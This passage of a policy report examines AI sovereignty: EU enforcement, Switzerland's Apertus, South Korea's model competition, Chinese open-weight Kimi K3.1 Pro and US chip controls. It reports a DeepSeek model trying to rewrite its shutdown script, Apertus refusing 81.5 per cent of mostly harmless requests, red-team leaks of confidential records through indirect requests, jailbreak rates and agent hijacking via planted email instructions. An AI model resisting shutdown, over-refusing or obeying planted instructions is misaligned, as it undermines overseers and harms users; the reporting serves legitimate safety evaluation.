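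The sovereignty bill would give the Commission a new conflict of interest. It would provide public computing power to "frontier AI priority projects", which must be pioneering, involve at least three member states and pool those states' computing resources. None of these criteria concerns safety. The bill's stated aims for such models include better reasoning and the ability to act as agents, which made the summer's incidents possible. Once on the market, a resulting model would fall under the AI Act, and the Commission would have to regulate a project it had helped to fund. The Parliament and the Council could still add the Code's safety framework and outside testing to the criteria, which would be a simple fix.

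Mistral's record gives no reason to assume that a European model is safer. The company signed the whole Code and so must give the AI Office a safety framework, though it does not have to publish it in full. In 2025, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index ranked Mistral near the bottom of 13 companies for disclosure, below OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's DeepSeek and Alibaba. The same year, the security company Enkrypt AI found two of Mistral's models about 60 times as likely as leading American ones to produce material on child sexual exploitation. The index measures disclosure rather than safety, Enkrypt sells safety tools, and Mistral has released newer models since. Even so, both results suggest that choosing a European model does not remove the need to test it.

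### Pressure from Washington

Shortly before the AI Act's enforcement powers began, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. The Commission had just announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act. It nevertheless sent its first requests under the AI Act in August and has pressed OpenAI and Anthropic twice since. These requests place little burden on the companies, and the effect of US pressure is more likely to show when the Commission has to decide whether to open formal cases and impose fines. It had not reached that point by early December.

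### The people needed to enforce the rules

The AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to Soares. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

Without enough skilled staff, the AI Office has to rely on what developers tell it, as Pour Demain and two other organisations warned in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk. Because the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, the organisations want the office to have the means to check claims about computing power and test results. CEPS wants the office to be able to run its own tests of a model's hacking skills. This matters because, as the RubyGems case shows, a regulator that waits for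 formal reports may wait a long time.

This does not show that Europe needs its own frontier developer. The AI Office's new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, came from Oxford, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports the office. As in Britain, a larger AI industry could supply the regulator with recruits or hire them away.

European supply would help enforcement more directly. If the Commission recalled a popular American model today, it would do to European hospitals and companies roughly what Washington did in June. Developers know this, so the threat of a recall is not very believable. It would be more believable if users could switch to a good European service. Successful European competitors would also leave American companies with fewer European sales to lose, and so less reason to obey the Act, but the bill would limit this effect because its purchasing rules cover only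 the public sector. For now, the shortage of European alternatives is a greater obstacle to enforcement.

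## National language models in Switzerland and South Korea

Switzerland and South Korea are spending public money on their own language models. Swiss universities built Apertus, a modest model whose training anyone can study. The South Korean government runs a competition between companies and wants the winners' models to rival the world's best. A domestic model of either kind could give a regulator the alternative that EU regulators lack, if someone has checked that it is safe.

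### Apertus

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025, with funding from the Swiss Confederation, according to USI's *Apertus* (2025). It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues write in *Apertus* (2025) that they trained both on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 processors at once. About 40 per cent of the text was not in English.

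A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token. For the larger model this gives

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

calculations. Version 1.5, which appeared in July 2026 and can also process images and sound, brings the total to about $7.1 \times 10^{24}$. Both figures are below the AI Act's threshold of $10^{25}$, so its strictest duties do not apply to Apertus automatically.

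Most developers of open-weight models publish the weights and little else. The Apertus team also publishes its training data, its code, copies of the model from different stages of training and a charter of the values it wants the model to follow.

Apertus is far behind the frontier. Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". It also trails some open-weight models of its own size or smaller. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the 70-billion-parameter model scored 46 per cent on tests with very long documents, while Qwen3.5, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters, scored 95 per cent. On short factual questions, Apertus answered 60 per cent wrongly and 23 per cent correctly.

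Apertus has had more than four million downloads, Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Downloads are a poor measure of use, but Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's user community, told Swissinfo that he knew of at least 70 organisations or projects running it. One is in Singapore, where developers adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages.

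### The South Korean competition

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build national language models, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* reports that the ministry planned to drop one team every six months. The state provides processors, data and help with hiring. The Korea Times (2025) put the state's investment at about 200 billion won ($136 million).

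The first cut, in January 2026, eliminated two teams instead of one. NC AI's scores were too low, and Naver Cloud violated a rule on independence (Venture Square, *Naver and NCsoft were eliminated in the first round*). The ministry then invited new applications for the empty place and chose a start-up, Motif Technologies. In August it eliminated Motif too, even though Motif had the best benchmark results (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

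Motif asked the ministry to publish the full scores, and the other teams agreed. 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, give the breakdown:

| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

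Motif finished only 3.2 points behind third place, and it lost more than that on the users' marks alone. It had also joined months after the others.

The three remaining teams will receive 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026). The ministry will then choose two winners, at the end of the year according to Herald Economy's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026), or early in 2027 according to 박's *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* (2026).

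The format may not last that long. Money Today (2026) reports that the ministry is considering a major restructuring because it believes the Korean models are significantly behind the frontier. One option is to concentrate support on a single frontier project instead of spreading it across rivals (Han, 2026, *Second Round of Dokpamo*).

### The dispute over Chinese components

Naver Cloud passed the benchmarks in January but failed the independence test, DigitalToday reports. It failed because its model used a vision encoder, with trained weights, from Qwen, a family of open-weight models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A vision encoder turns an image into numbers a language model can process. Naver argued that the encoder was a proven, standard part and that it had built the core of the model itself. The ministry did not consider this argument in its evaluation, according to The Asia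 Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026).

The ministry let teams use published designs but required them to train the weights themselves from scratch. Naver's encoder failed this requirement because Alibaba had trained it.

The head of another Korean start-up alleged that Upstage's whole model derived from one by the Chinese developer Zhipu. Upstage showed its training records at a public session, and the accuser apologised. Compliance with the ministry's rule can therefore be checked, but only if a team keeps good records and is willing to show them.

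The rule does little to protect South Korea from a cut-off, because Alibaba cannot withdraw an encoder that Naver has already downloaded. It makes more sense as a test of skill. A team that has trained every part of its model knows what data went in and has a better chance of tracing a fault. But a new encoder isn't necessarily safer than one that thousands of developers have used, and the independence test did not compare them on safety. The test also didn't stop teams from depending on American chips, so in the terms used earlier, this is weak sovereignty with a strict rule for one layer of the stack.

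### How the Swiss team tried to make Apertus safe

The Apertus team removed personal information and abusive text from the training data, and left out websites whose owners had barred AI crawlers. It also changed the training method so that the model would not memorise its training text. A model normally learns to predict every token in a passage, but Apertus skips some of them, chosen by a formula based on the preceding 50 tokens. The same passage therefore has the same gaps each time it appears, and the model never learns the full sequence.

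Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested this with passages that appeared up to 128 times in the training data, and the model generally could not reproduce them. The exceptions were famous texts such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays. The web has many slightly different copies of these, so the gaps fall in different places.

These measures protect privacy and copyright but do not remove scientific knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, so the team also relies on training the model to refuse. Refusals made up only about 16,000 of the 3.7 million text conversations (0.4 per cent) in version 1.5's first round of instruction training. Most of the refusal behaviour came from later stages, and it extended to harmless requests. On a set of requests that sound dangerous but are mostly harmless, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6 to 81.5 per cent, though Xu and colleagues note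 that some of those requests do deserve a refusal.

The smaller Apertus model now complies with 1.3 per cent of plainly harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard safety test, and with 31.5 per cent when testers use jailbreaks written by people. Across both kinds of request, the smaller model complies with 26.5 per cent and the larger with 29.1 per cent. Meta's Llama 3.3 does worse, at 39.2 per cent, but a Qwen model about the size of the smaller Apertus complies with only 1.6 per cent, so a small model can resist these attacks much better than Apertus does.

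The team chose not to try to make the first version of Apertus resist jailbreaks, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. It argued that whoever runs the model should add filters instead. But the developers supply no output filter, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, so a small town or clinic that installs Apertus has to find one.

The team also did some red-teaming on version 1.5, deliberately trying to get harmful results from the model. They removed the refusals from copies of it and checked by hand how useful these copies would be for weapons of mass destruction, other dual-use work and child sexual abuse. A serious finding could have blocked the release. Independent testers got early access to the same copies. This is the right test for an open-weight model because it measures what an attacker could get after removing the safeguards.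 The team keeps the detailed criteria secret because they could help attackers, and provides the review only on request, so the public cannot easily judge how thorough it was.

### What an outside test found

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026), from Switzerland's Idiap Research Institute, tested whether Apertus 1.5 can keep information confidential. The study imitated services such as a hospital's patient portal and a tax office. Each model received invented records of three people and an instruction to show users only their own. The tester then posed as an ordinary user seeking someone else's data.

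When the user asked directly, the larger Apertus model revealed the data 4 per cent of the time and the smaller one 26 per cent. With a simple indirect request, the rates rose to 95 and 96 per cent. A stricter instruction barely helped. Given the same indirect request, Google's Gemma 4 models revealed the data at most 1 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 10 per cent, though some other open models also did badly.

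Otroshi Shahreza tested the models alone, without the access controls that a sensible hospital would add, so the result does not mean that Apertus would leak 95 per cent of a real hospital's records. If the software never gives the model another patient's file, the model cannot reveal it. But hospitals and public offices are among the main customers for sovereign models, and some will assume that a model made in their own country is safe with confidential data.

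One researcher found this failure by asking short, ordinary questions after the model had passed its developers' release review. This supports the worry that small teams lack the means for serious testing. The Swiss team had reasonably concentrated on weapons and abuse, but it missed this more everyday weakness.

Apertus's safety testing also has gaps in language coverage. Models often refuse less reliably in languages with little training data, so translating a harmful request can work as a jailbreak. The first Apertus had instruction training in 149 languages, but its main multilingual safety test covered 12, including Korean, Thai and Serbian but none of Switzerland's four national languages. For version 1.5, Xu and colleagues measured bias and toxic output with three tests in English, and toxicity in other languages with a fourth.

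### Safety in the South Korean scoring

The South Korean government reviewed every model in its competition, but mainly for quality. The published scores have no separate mark for safety. The experts may have considered safety as part of their 35 points, but the totals don't show whether a team filtered dangerous data, trained its model to refuse harmful requests or tested its safeguards.

The teams may still have done safety work. LG, for example, built a safety test that covers Korean historical and cultural sensitivities as well as general harms. But a developer's own test is weaker evidence than one that a public body runs on all the entries. The scoring also gave teams little visible reason to use scarce computing time on safety. The top three were only 1.6 points apart, so a model that annoyed users by refusing too often could have lost a place.

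South Korea could fix this more easily than most governments. The ministry already sets the tests and hands out the chips, so it could make meeting a safety threshold a condition of staying in the competition. A Swiss regulator would find it harder to influence Apertus, because the universities have already published the weights.

### Whether domestic models fit local languages and law

The evidence for better language coverage is strong for Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. Xu and colleagues asked bilingual people to rate translations from German without telling them which model produced each one. For Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, the smaller Apertus 1.5 model scored 77 out of 100, up from 52 for the first version. EuroLLM, a European model, scored 3.5, and a small model from France's Mistral scored zero.

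The raters came from the developers and their professional contacts, and the test did not include the best American models, so it does not show that every foreign developer neglects Romansh. Still, the gap is large, and local help seems to have mattered. Lia Rumantscha, the main Romansh language organisation, says its translation system contributed to the improvement (*Lia Rumantscha*, 2026).

Apertus's Swiss origin helped less with Swiss German. The model scored 34 for the Bernese dialect and 28 for the St. Gallen dialect. It beat the same two rivals, but a translation rated that low is of little use to a doctor explaining a treatment.

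Fluency in a country's languages doesn't guarantee accuracy about its history either. Between 1926 and 1973 the Swiss foundation Pro Juventute took about 600 children of the Yenish minority from their families, which the Swiss government has described as a crime against humanity. The programme's official name makes it sound like a relief effort. Otroshi Shahreza asked models about it and counted the answers that left out the forced removals. The smaller Apertus model left them out in 75 per cent of its answers, the larger Apertus in 22 per cent, and Google's larger Gemma 4 model in 7 per cent. Each model gave only 72 answers, but the results suggest that a Swiss model isn't necessarily more reliable than a foreign one on Swiss history.

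The claim about local law can mean that developers obey the law when they build a model, or that the model respects it in use. There is a good case that Apertus's developers did the first. They say they built it to meet the AI Act's requirements, and when a website had barred crawlers, they removed its content even from copies of the web made before the ban.

The evidence on the second is weaker. Otroshi Shahreza asked models to republish other people's work without the author's name or rights notice, which Swiss copyright law protects. The two Apertus models complied 54 and 70 per cent of the time, and Gemma 4 and several others complied more often. But adding an instruction to respect copyright improved the results for Gemma 4 and Llama 3.3, but not for Apertus. An organisation that wants a model to follow Swiss rules might therefore find some foreign models easier to control.

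### What openness lets outsiders see

The Swiss team's full openness also helped the Idiap test. Because the team publishes the model at each stage, Otroshi Shahreza could follow the confidentiality problem through training. In the smaller model, the indirect request worked 71 per cent of the time after the first round of instruction training. The success rate rose to 82 per cent after a stage that rewards correct answers to problems such as mathematics, and to 97 per cent after one that teaches the model to prefer highly rated answers. The final stage, which aligns the model with the project's charter, made little difference.

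An outsider could have found the leak in a closed model too, but would not have known where it came from. The developers now know which stages to change, and so does any other team that uses a similar method.

The published training data is harder to use, because inspecting 15 trillion tokens takes search tools, computing power and time. Most people will find the summary of training data that the AI Act requires more useful. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries. Its *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gives the Apertus summary a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, because the summary mentions web crawlers without explaining how the team used them. Specialists can find more in the datasets themselves, but a newspaper would have to hire one to find out whether Apertus was trained on its articles.

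### Whether models behind the frontier add catastrophic risk

Apertus probably adds very little catastrophic risk today. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, the larger model scores 56.7 per cent, compared with 25 for guessing. Llama 3.3, which anyone could already download, scores 57.1, so an attacker would gain almost nothing by switching to Apertus. The test measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack, but Apertus is also an unlikely choice for carrying one out because it is weak at long and complex tasks.

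Propaganda is one exception. Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that a model fluent in many small languages could run influence campaigns in places where earlier models wrote too badly to fool anyone. They tested for this by hand and found nothing serious enough to delay the release. This fluency is the model's main advantage over foreign rivals and could also add the most risk, although such campaigns would normally fall well short of a catastrophe.

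Xu and colleagues say that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is its limited capability rather than its alignment. That defence weakens whenever the team improves the model. Between the two versions, scores on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, rose by about two percentage points, along with general ability.

Being behind the frontier also protects only temporarily, because a national model a few years behind the leaders would eventually match Mythos Preview's hacking skills. By then, defenders would have had longer to prepare, and other open-weight models might already offer the same skills, in which case the national model would again add little risk. The risk is greater if a national programme catches up quickly and publishes its weights before anyone else has released an equally capable model.

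South Korea is more likely than Switzerland to reach that point, because its stated aim is to catch up. SK Telecom's latest model has 688 billion parameters, almost ten times as many as the larger Apertus (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*). A ministry official said that even Motif, the team the ministry eliminated, came close to the leading companies on some difficult coding and agent tests (안, 2026, *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*). The ministry is now discussing a new support system for top-level models. If it funds a frontier model, it will also need to fund the kind of testing AISI gave Mythos and get the results before the winning team publishes anything.

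## Kimi K3.1 Pro and reliance on Chinese open-weight models

For most countries, downloading a strong model is far easier than training one, and the strongest downloadable models are Chinese. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that anyone can now run the model independently of Moonshot. A month later Britain's AISI found it about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to vetted organisations.

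### What a downloaded copy gives and takes away

A government that holds a copy of a model's weights cannot lose the model in a cut-off like the one in June, because the supplier plays no part in running it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists other benefits. Users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to particular tasks and count on it not changing. A government can therefore keep using the same version it tested.

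For the same reason, the developer loses most of its means of preventing misuse. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could add a classifier on its own servers and protect every user at once. Moonshot can do that for customers of its online service. It can also publish a corrected version of the model, but it can't make people who run their own copies install it. As with Apertus, anyone who has the weights can also train away the refusals.

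Losing a supplier's safeguards can greatly change how a model behaves. In a test by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI-safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the supplier's safeguards and 12 per cent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

Open weights benefit whoever runs the model but expose everyone to its risks. A country that bans K3.1 Pro from its ministries gives up those benefits, and attackers can still use the model against that country.

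### What Moonshot removed from the training

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training its earlier model, Kimi K3, much further. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training continued. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. For the public release, the company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

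Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and must make the program run code the model chooses. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, the released version solved 81 per cent, and the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

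Without the cuts, the extra training would have added 57.2 percentage points. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Most of the remaining improvement probably came from general programming skill, since a model that understands code well enough to repair it can also find ways to break it. A developer may not be able to filter out a model's hacking ability while keeping it excellent at programming.

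An attacker could make up some of the loss by trying more often. Suppose that every task is equally hard and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. Solving 81 per cent of tasks within three attempts means that

$$1-(1-p)^3 = 0.81, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.42$$

At that rate the released model would solve about 89 per cent within four attempts and 94 per cent within five, compared with 90.5 for the unfiltered version. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this, but they are easy to make. Someone with enough computing power could also put security material back by training the model further.

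Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but did not gain full control in any of the 41 tasks that British and American government testers set it, so Moonshot's test seems much easier. The 81 per cent therefore does not mean that K3.1 Pro can exploit four in five real flaws. The comparison between the two versions is still valuable, because developers rarely publish results with and without a safety measure. These results suggest that filtering at these stages reduces risk modestly.

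Moonshot argues that the reduction is enough because open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scores higher, at 85.7 per cent. On this reasoning, K3.1 Pro gives attackers little they could not already get. But the public versions of closed models come with monitoring and filters that a downloaded copy of an open model lacks, so an open model can still be dangerous when an equally capable closed one is already public.

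The standard also loosens over time. If each developer may publish any model that is no more dangerous than its rivals' models, the permitted level of danger rises whenever one of them releases a stronger model. DeepSeek's new policy, published on 3 December, has a similar weakness because it compares each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. But according to ChinaTechNews, the policy requires separate approval before DeepSeek publishes weights, so a model that is safe enough for the company's online service may be available only there.

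### How far open models trail closed ones

The delay between closed and open models matters because defenders can use it to repair their systems. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It tested them on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", which it had also used to test Mythos Preview. China's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on the short tasks, but on "The Last Ones" it matched only one released almost seven months earlier.

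Another estimate, from CAISI, covers a range of abilities and puts American models roughly eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It is based on an April evaluation of DeepSeek V4, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. A lag of four to eight months fits most of the evidence, though a single model can do better or worse on a particular skill.

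*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how quickly Moonshot was catching up. In July, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on "The Last Ones" on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. But on the 41 tasks mentioned above, which involve flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best models did so in about 20.

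K3.1 Pro closed much of that gap in three months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new networks with better defences. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi completed the attack on one network, "Doing Life", in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. With so few attempts, these differences are weak evidence of which model is better. Neither model took over the hardest network, "Zero Energy", although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had.

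Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, so Anthropic's restriction kept this level of hacking ability out of general circulation for about five months. That fits AISI's estimate and is slightly shorter than the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic predicted in June. The EU's cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5 only in September, about eight weeks before anyone could download a comparable model.

However, Moonshot's release also helped defenders who had lacked earlier access to such models. The French water company that could not get Mythos to search its own software can use K3.1 Pro without permission from Anthropic or the US government. Moonshot also makes this argument, citing old code that rarely gets a security review. How much the release helps depends on whether such organisations have the staff to run the model and fix the flaws it finds before attackers exploit them. Britain's National Cyber Security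 Centre (NCSC) expects today's best closed models to have open-weight equivalents in 2027, so defenders are likely to face the same race against attackers again, with more capable models on both sides.

### What the US government found, and its interest in the answer

In 2025, CAISI's first large evaluation of Chinese models compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that DeepSeek's models answered 94 per cent of malicious prompts in a jailbreaking test, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

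CAISI also tested "agent hijacking", in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. An agent that sorts a ministry's email, for example, might open a message telling it to send the ministry's passwords to a stranger. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the American models to follow such instructions. In a later evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI delivered these attacks through emails, calendar events and documents. It chose the most effective of 31 published attacks for each model and situation, as a serious attacker would.

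For a government that wants to run a Chinese model, the hijacking result is more worrying than the jailbreaking result. An attacker who hijacks the government's own agents can use them against it even if all its staff behave well, whereas jailbreaking mostly lets users misuse the model. Hosting the model in the government's own country does not prevent hijacking, though the host can limit which files and tools the agents can access.

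Answers on political topics vary greatly with the language of the question. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party positions in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, but very few in Spanish or Arabic. The problem is therefore greater for schools in Singapore or Taiwan than for a town hall in Spain. These results concern older models and do not show how K3.1 Pro would answer.

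The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for CAISI's work, also aims to secure American leadership in AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reflects that aim by counting low "adoption" among DeepSeek's shortcomings, alongside performance, cost and security. Being less popular than an American product is a commercial weakness, but it doesn't endanger users.

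Congress is more open about this interest. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described open weights as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and compared Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment that the US spent billions of dollars removing. Its first set of recommendations is to build an American alternative. The comparison with telephone equipment is only partly convincing, because telephone companies rely on the manufacturer for repairs and updates, whereas a downloaded model keeps working without its developer. But replacing a model can still be expensive once an organisation has built its software around it.

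American companies use Kimi models. According to Fortune (2026), the delivery company DoorDash gives simpler work to Kimi K2.6, and the programming start-up Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its own coding agent. The committee concedes that the US has no open-weight model that competes on price and performance.

Chinese commentators see the same spread of models as freeing countries from American control. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), in its introduction to a translated American think-tank report, argues that Washington has used the world's dependence on American software as a weapon, for example against Russia, and that Chinese models weaken that control. Countries that fear being cut off do benefit, but the argument leaves out their new dependence on Chinese developers.

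A tester with an interest in the results can still measure accurately. The findings on hacking are the easiest to trust, because Britain's AISI helped produce some of them. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found Kimi K3 much more reliable in long attacks than earlier open-weight models. The findings on political content deserve more caution, because a US agency chose the questions and decided which answers were misleading. A country that plans to rely on a Chinese model would benefit from repeating those tests in its own languages.

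### Attacks so far

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC said the methods were not new, but AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

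This is better evidence of harm than a laboratory test, but it does not show how much of the harm comes from open weights. Some attackers used resold access, so keeping a model on a company's servers did not stop criminals from using it. K3.1 Pro also cannot explain the start of the rise, because Moonshot had not published its weights in September.

The low price of open models probably matters. An attempt on "The Last Ones" cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's closed models. AISI estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. K3.1 Pro's successful attacks on the newer networks cost about $42 each. At three successes in ten attempts, an attacker would pay roughly $140 per success if failures cost the same. K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of AISI's hacking tasks, so the attacker would not need a jailbreak.

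As with Mythos Preview, AISI's tests do not show that K3.1 Pro could break into a well-defended network. That agrees with the NCSC's view that ordinary precautions still work. But many organisations neglect them, as the Medicare breach showed, and cheap, persistent attacks make it more likely that somebody will find the resulting gaps. The NCSC was also describing attacks that happened before K3.1 Pro could have had much effect.

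### China's draft export controls

China's government may limit future releases. Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) reports that in July, as GLM-5.2 and similar models approached the frontier, analysts were warning that Beijing might change its rules. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse.

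The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or research papers. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The American order in June restricted the use of models that never left American servers. China's draft, by contrast, covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Brazilian bank could keep using a Chinese model over the internet, but might need Beijing's approval to install an unpublished one in its own data centre.

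The exemption protects countries that already hold Chinese weights. Their access to the next version is less secure, because Beijing could refuse even a simplified licence. But a public release reaches every country at once, so Beijing could not use that licence to punish one government while supplying its neighbours. It could do so more easily with unpublished models.

Licensing could also make AI safer. A government can stop open weights from spreading only before they are published, and only China's government clearly has the authority to stop Moonshot from publishing them. British and American testers published their findings on Kimi K3 four days before its weights were due to be released, but they could only warn people. They published their K3.1 Pro results more than a month after the model became available for anyone to download. If Beijing required a serious test of a model's hacking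 ability before granting a licence, the requirement would protect countries that have no say over Chinese developers. The published outline of the draft does not commit Beijing to such a test.

### What a country controls when it runs Chinese weights

A country that runs K3.1 Pro on its own machines decides where the data go, who may use the model and when to switch it off. It has more control in these respects than a customer of Anthropic or OpenAI. It owns a working copy and has full legal authority over how people use that copy within its borders.

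A country that uses K3.1 Pro still needs hardware to run it. The model is built on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, about the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. A ministry can afford that, but a village clinic cannot. The most suitable chips are also American, so a ban on new chip sales would still hurt the country.

A downloaded copy also becomes outdated. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, a hospital could keep using K3.1 Pro to summarise patient records for years, but a cyber defence agency would fall behind within months as attackers moved to newer models. A country could keep improving its copy only if it had engineers who could train a model of that size.

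It also does not know what the model was trained on, because Moonshot, unlike the Apertus team, did not describe its training data in any detail at launch. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. The committee has an incentive to stress the danger, but the difficulty is real, because nobody can rule out hidden behaviour by reading a model's weights as they would read a program. South Korea's rule against components with foreign-trained weights is one response to this problem.

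A government that adopts K3.1 Pro has to supply its own filters, as users of Apertus do, and must also monitor its agents and repair faults as they appear. A national agency could do this once and offer the protected model to every hospital and town hall. If each of them downloads its own copy, many will run it with no safeguards.

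## Controls on exported AI chips and the data centres of the Gulf

American companies design most of the chips that run large models, including the chips a country would need to run Kimi K3.1 Pro. The US government can therefore influence AI in countries where it has little other authority, by deciding who may buy chips, how many and on what conditions. It cannot recall a chip once the buyer has it, so its influence depends largely on the buyer wanting more. Some American lawmakers also want exported chips to reveal their location. That would help enforce the export rules, and perhaps one day an international safety agreement, but some buyers see it as spying.

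### From three tiers of countries to separate deals

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. Frazier counts 18 close allies, such as Britain and Germany, that could buy American chips more or less freely, and 25 countries under US arms embargoes that could buy practically none. Most of the world was in the middle tier and faced a cap on total purchases. The National (2025) lists the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Israel, India and Switzerland in this tier. The rule also introduced controls on exporting the weights of some advanced models.

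Biden officials assumed that foreign governments would accept conditions to get the best chips, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*. But chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. Meanwhile, older licence requirements stayed in force for the Gulf, and Washington negotiated with one country at a time.

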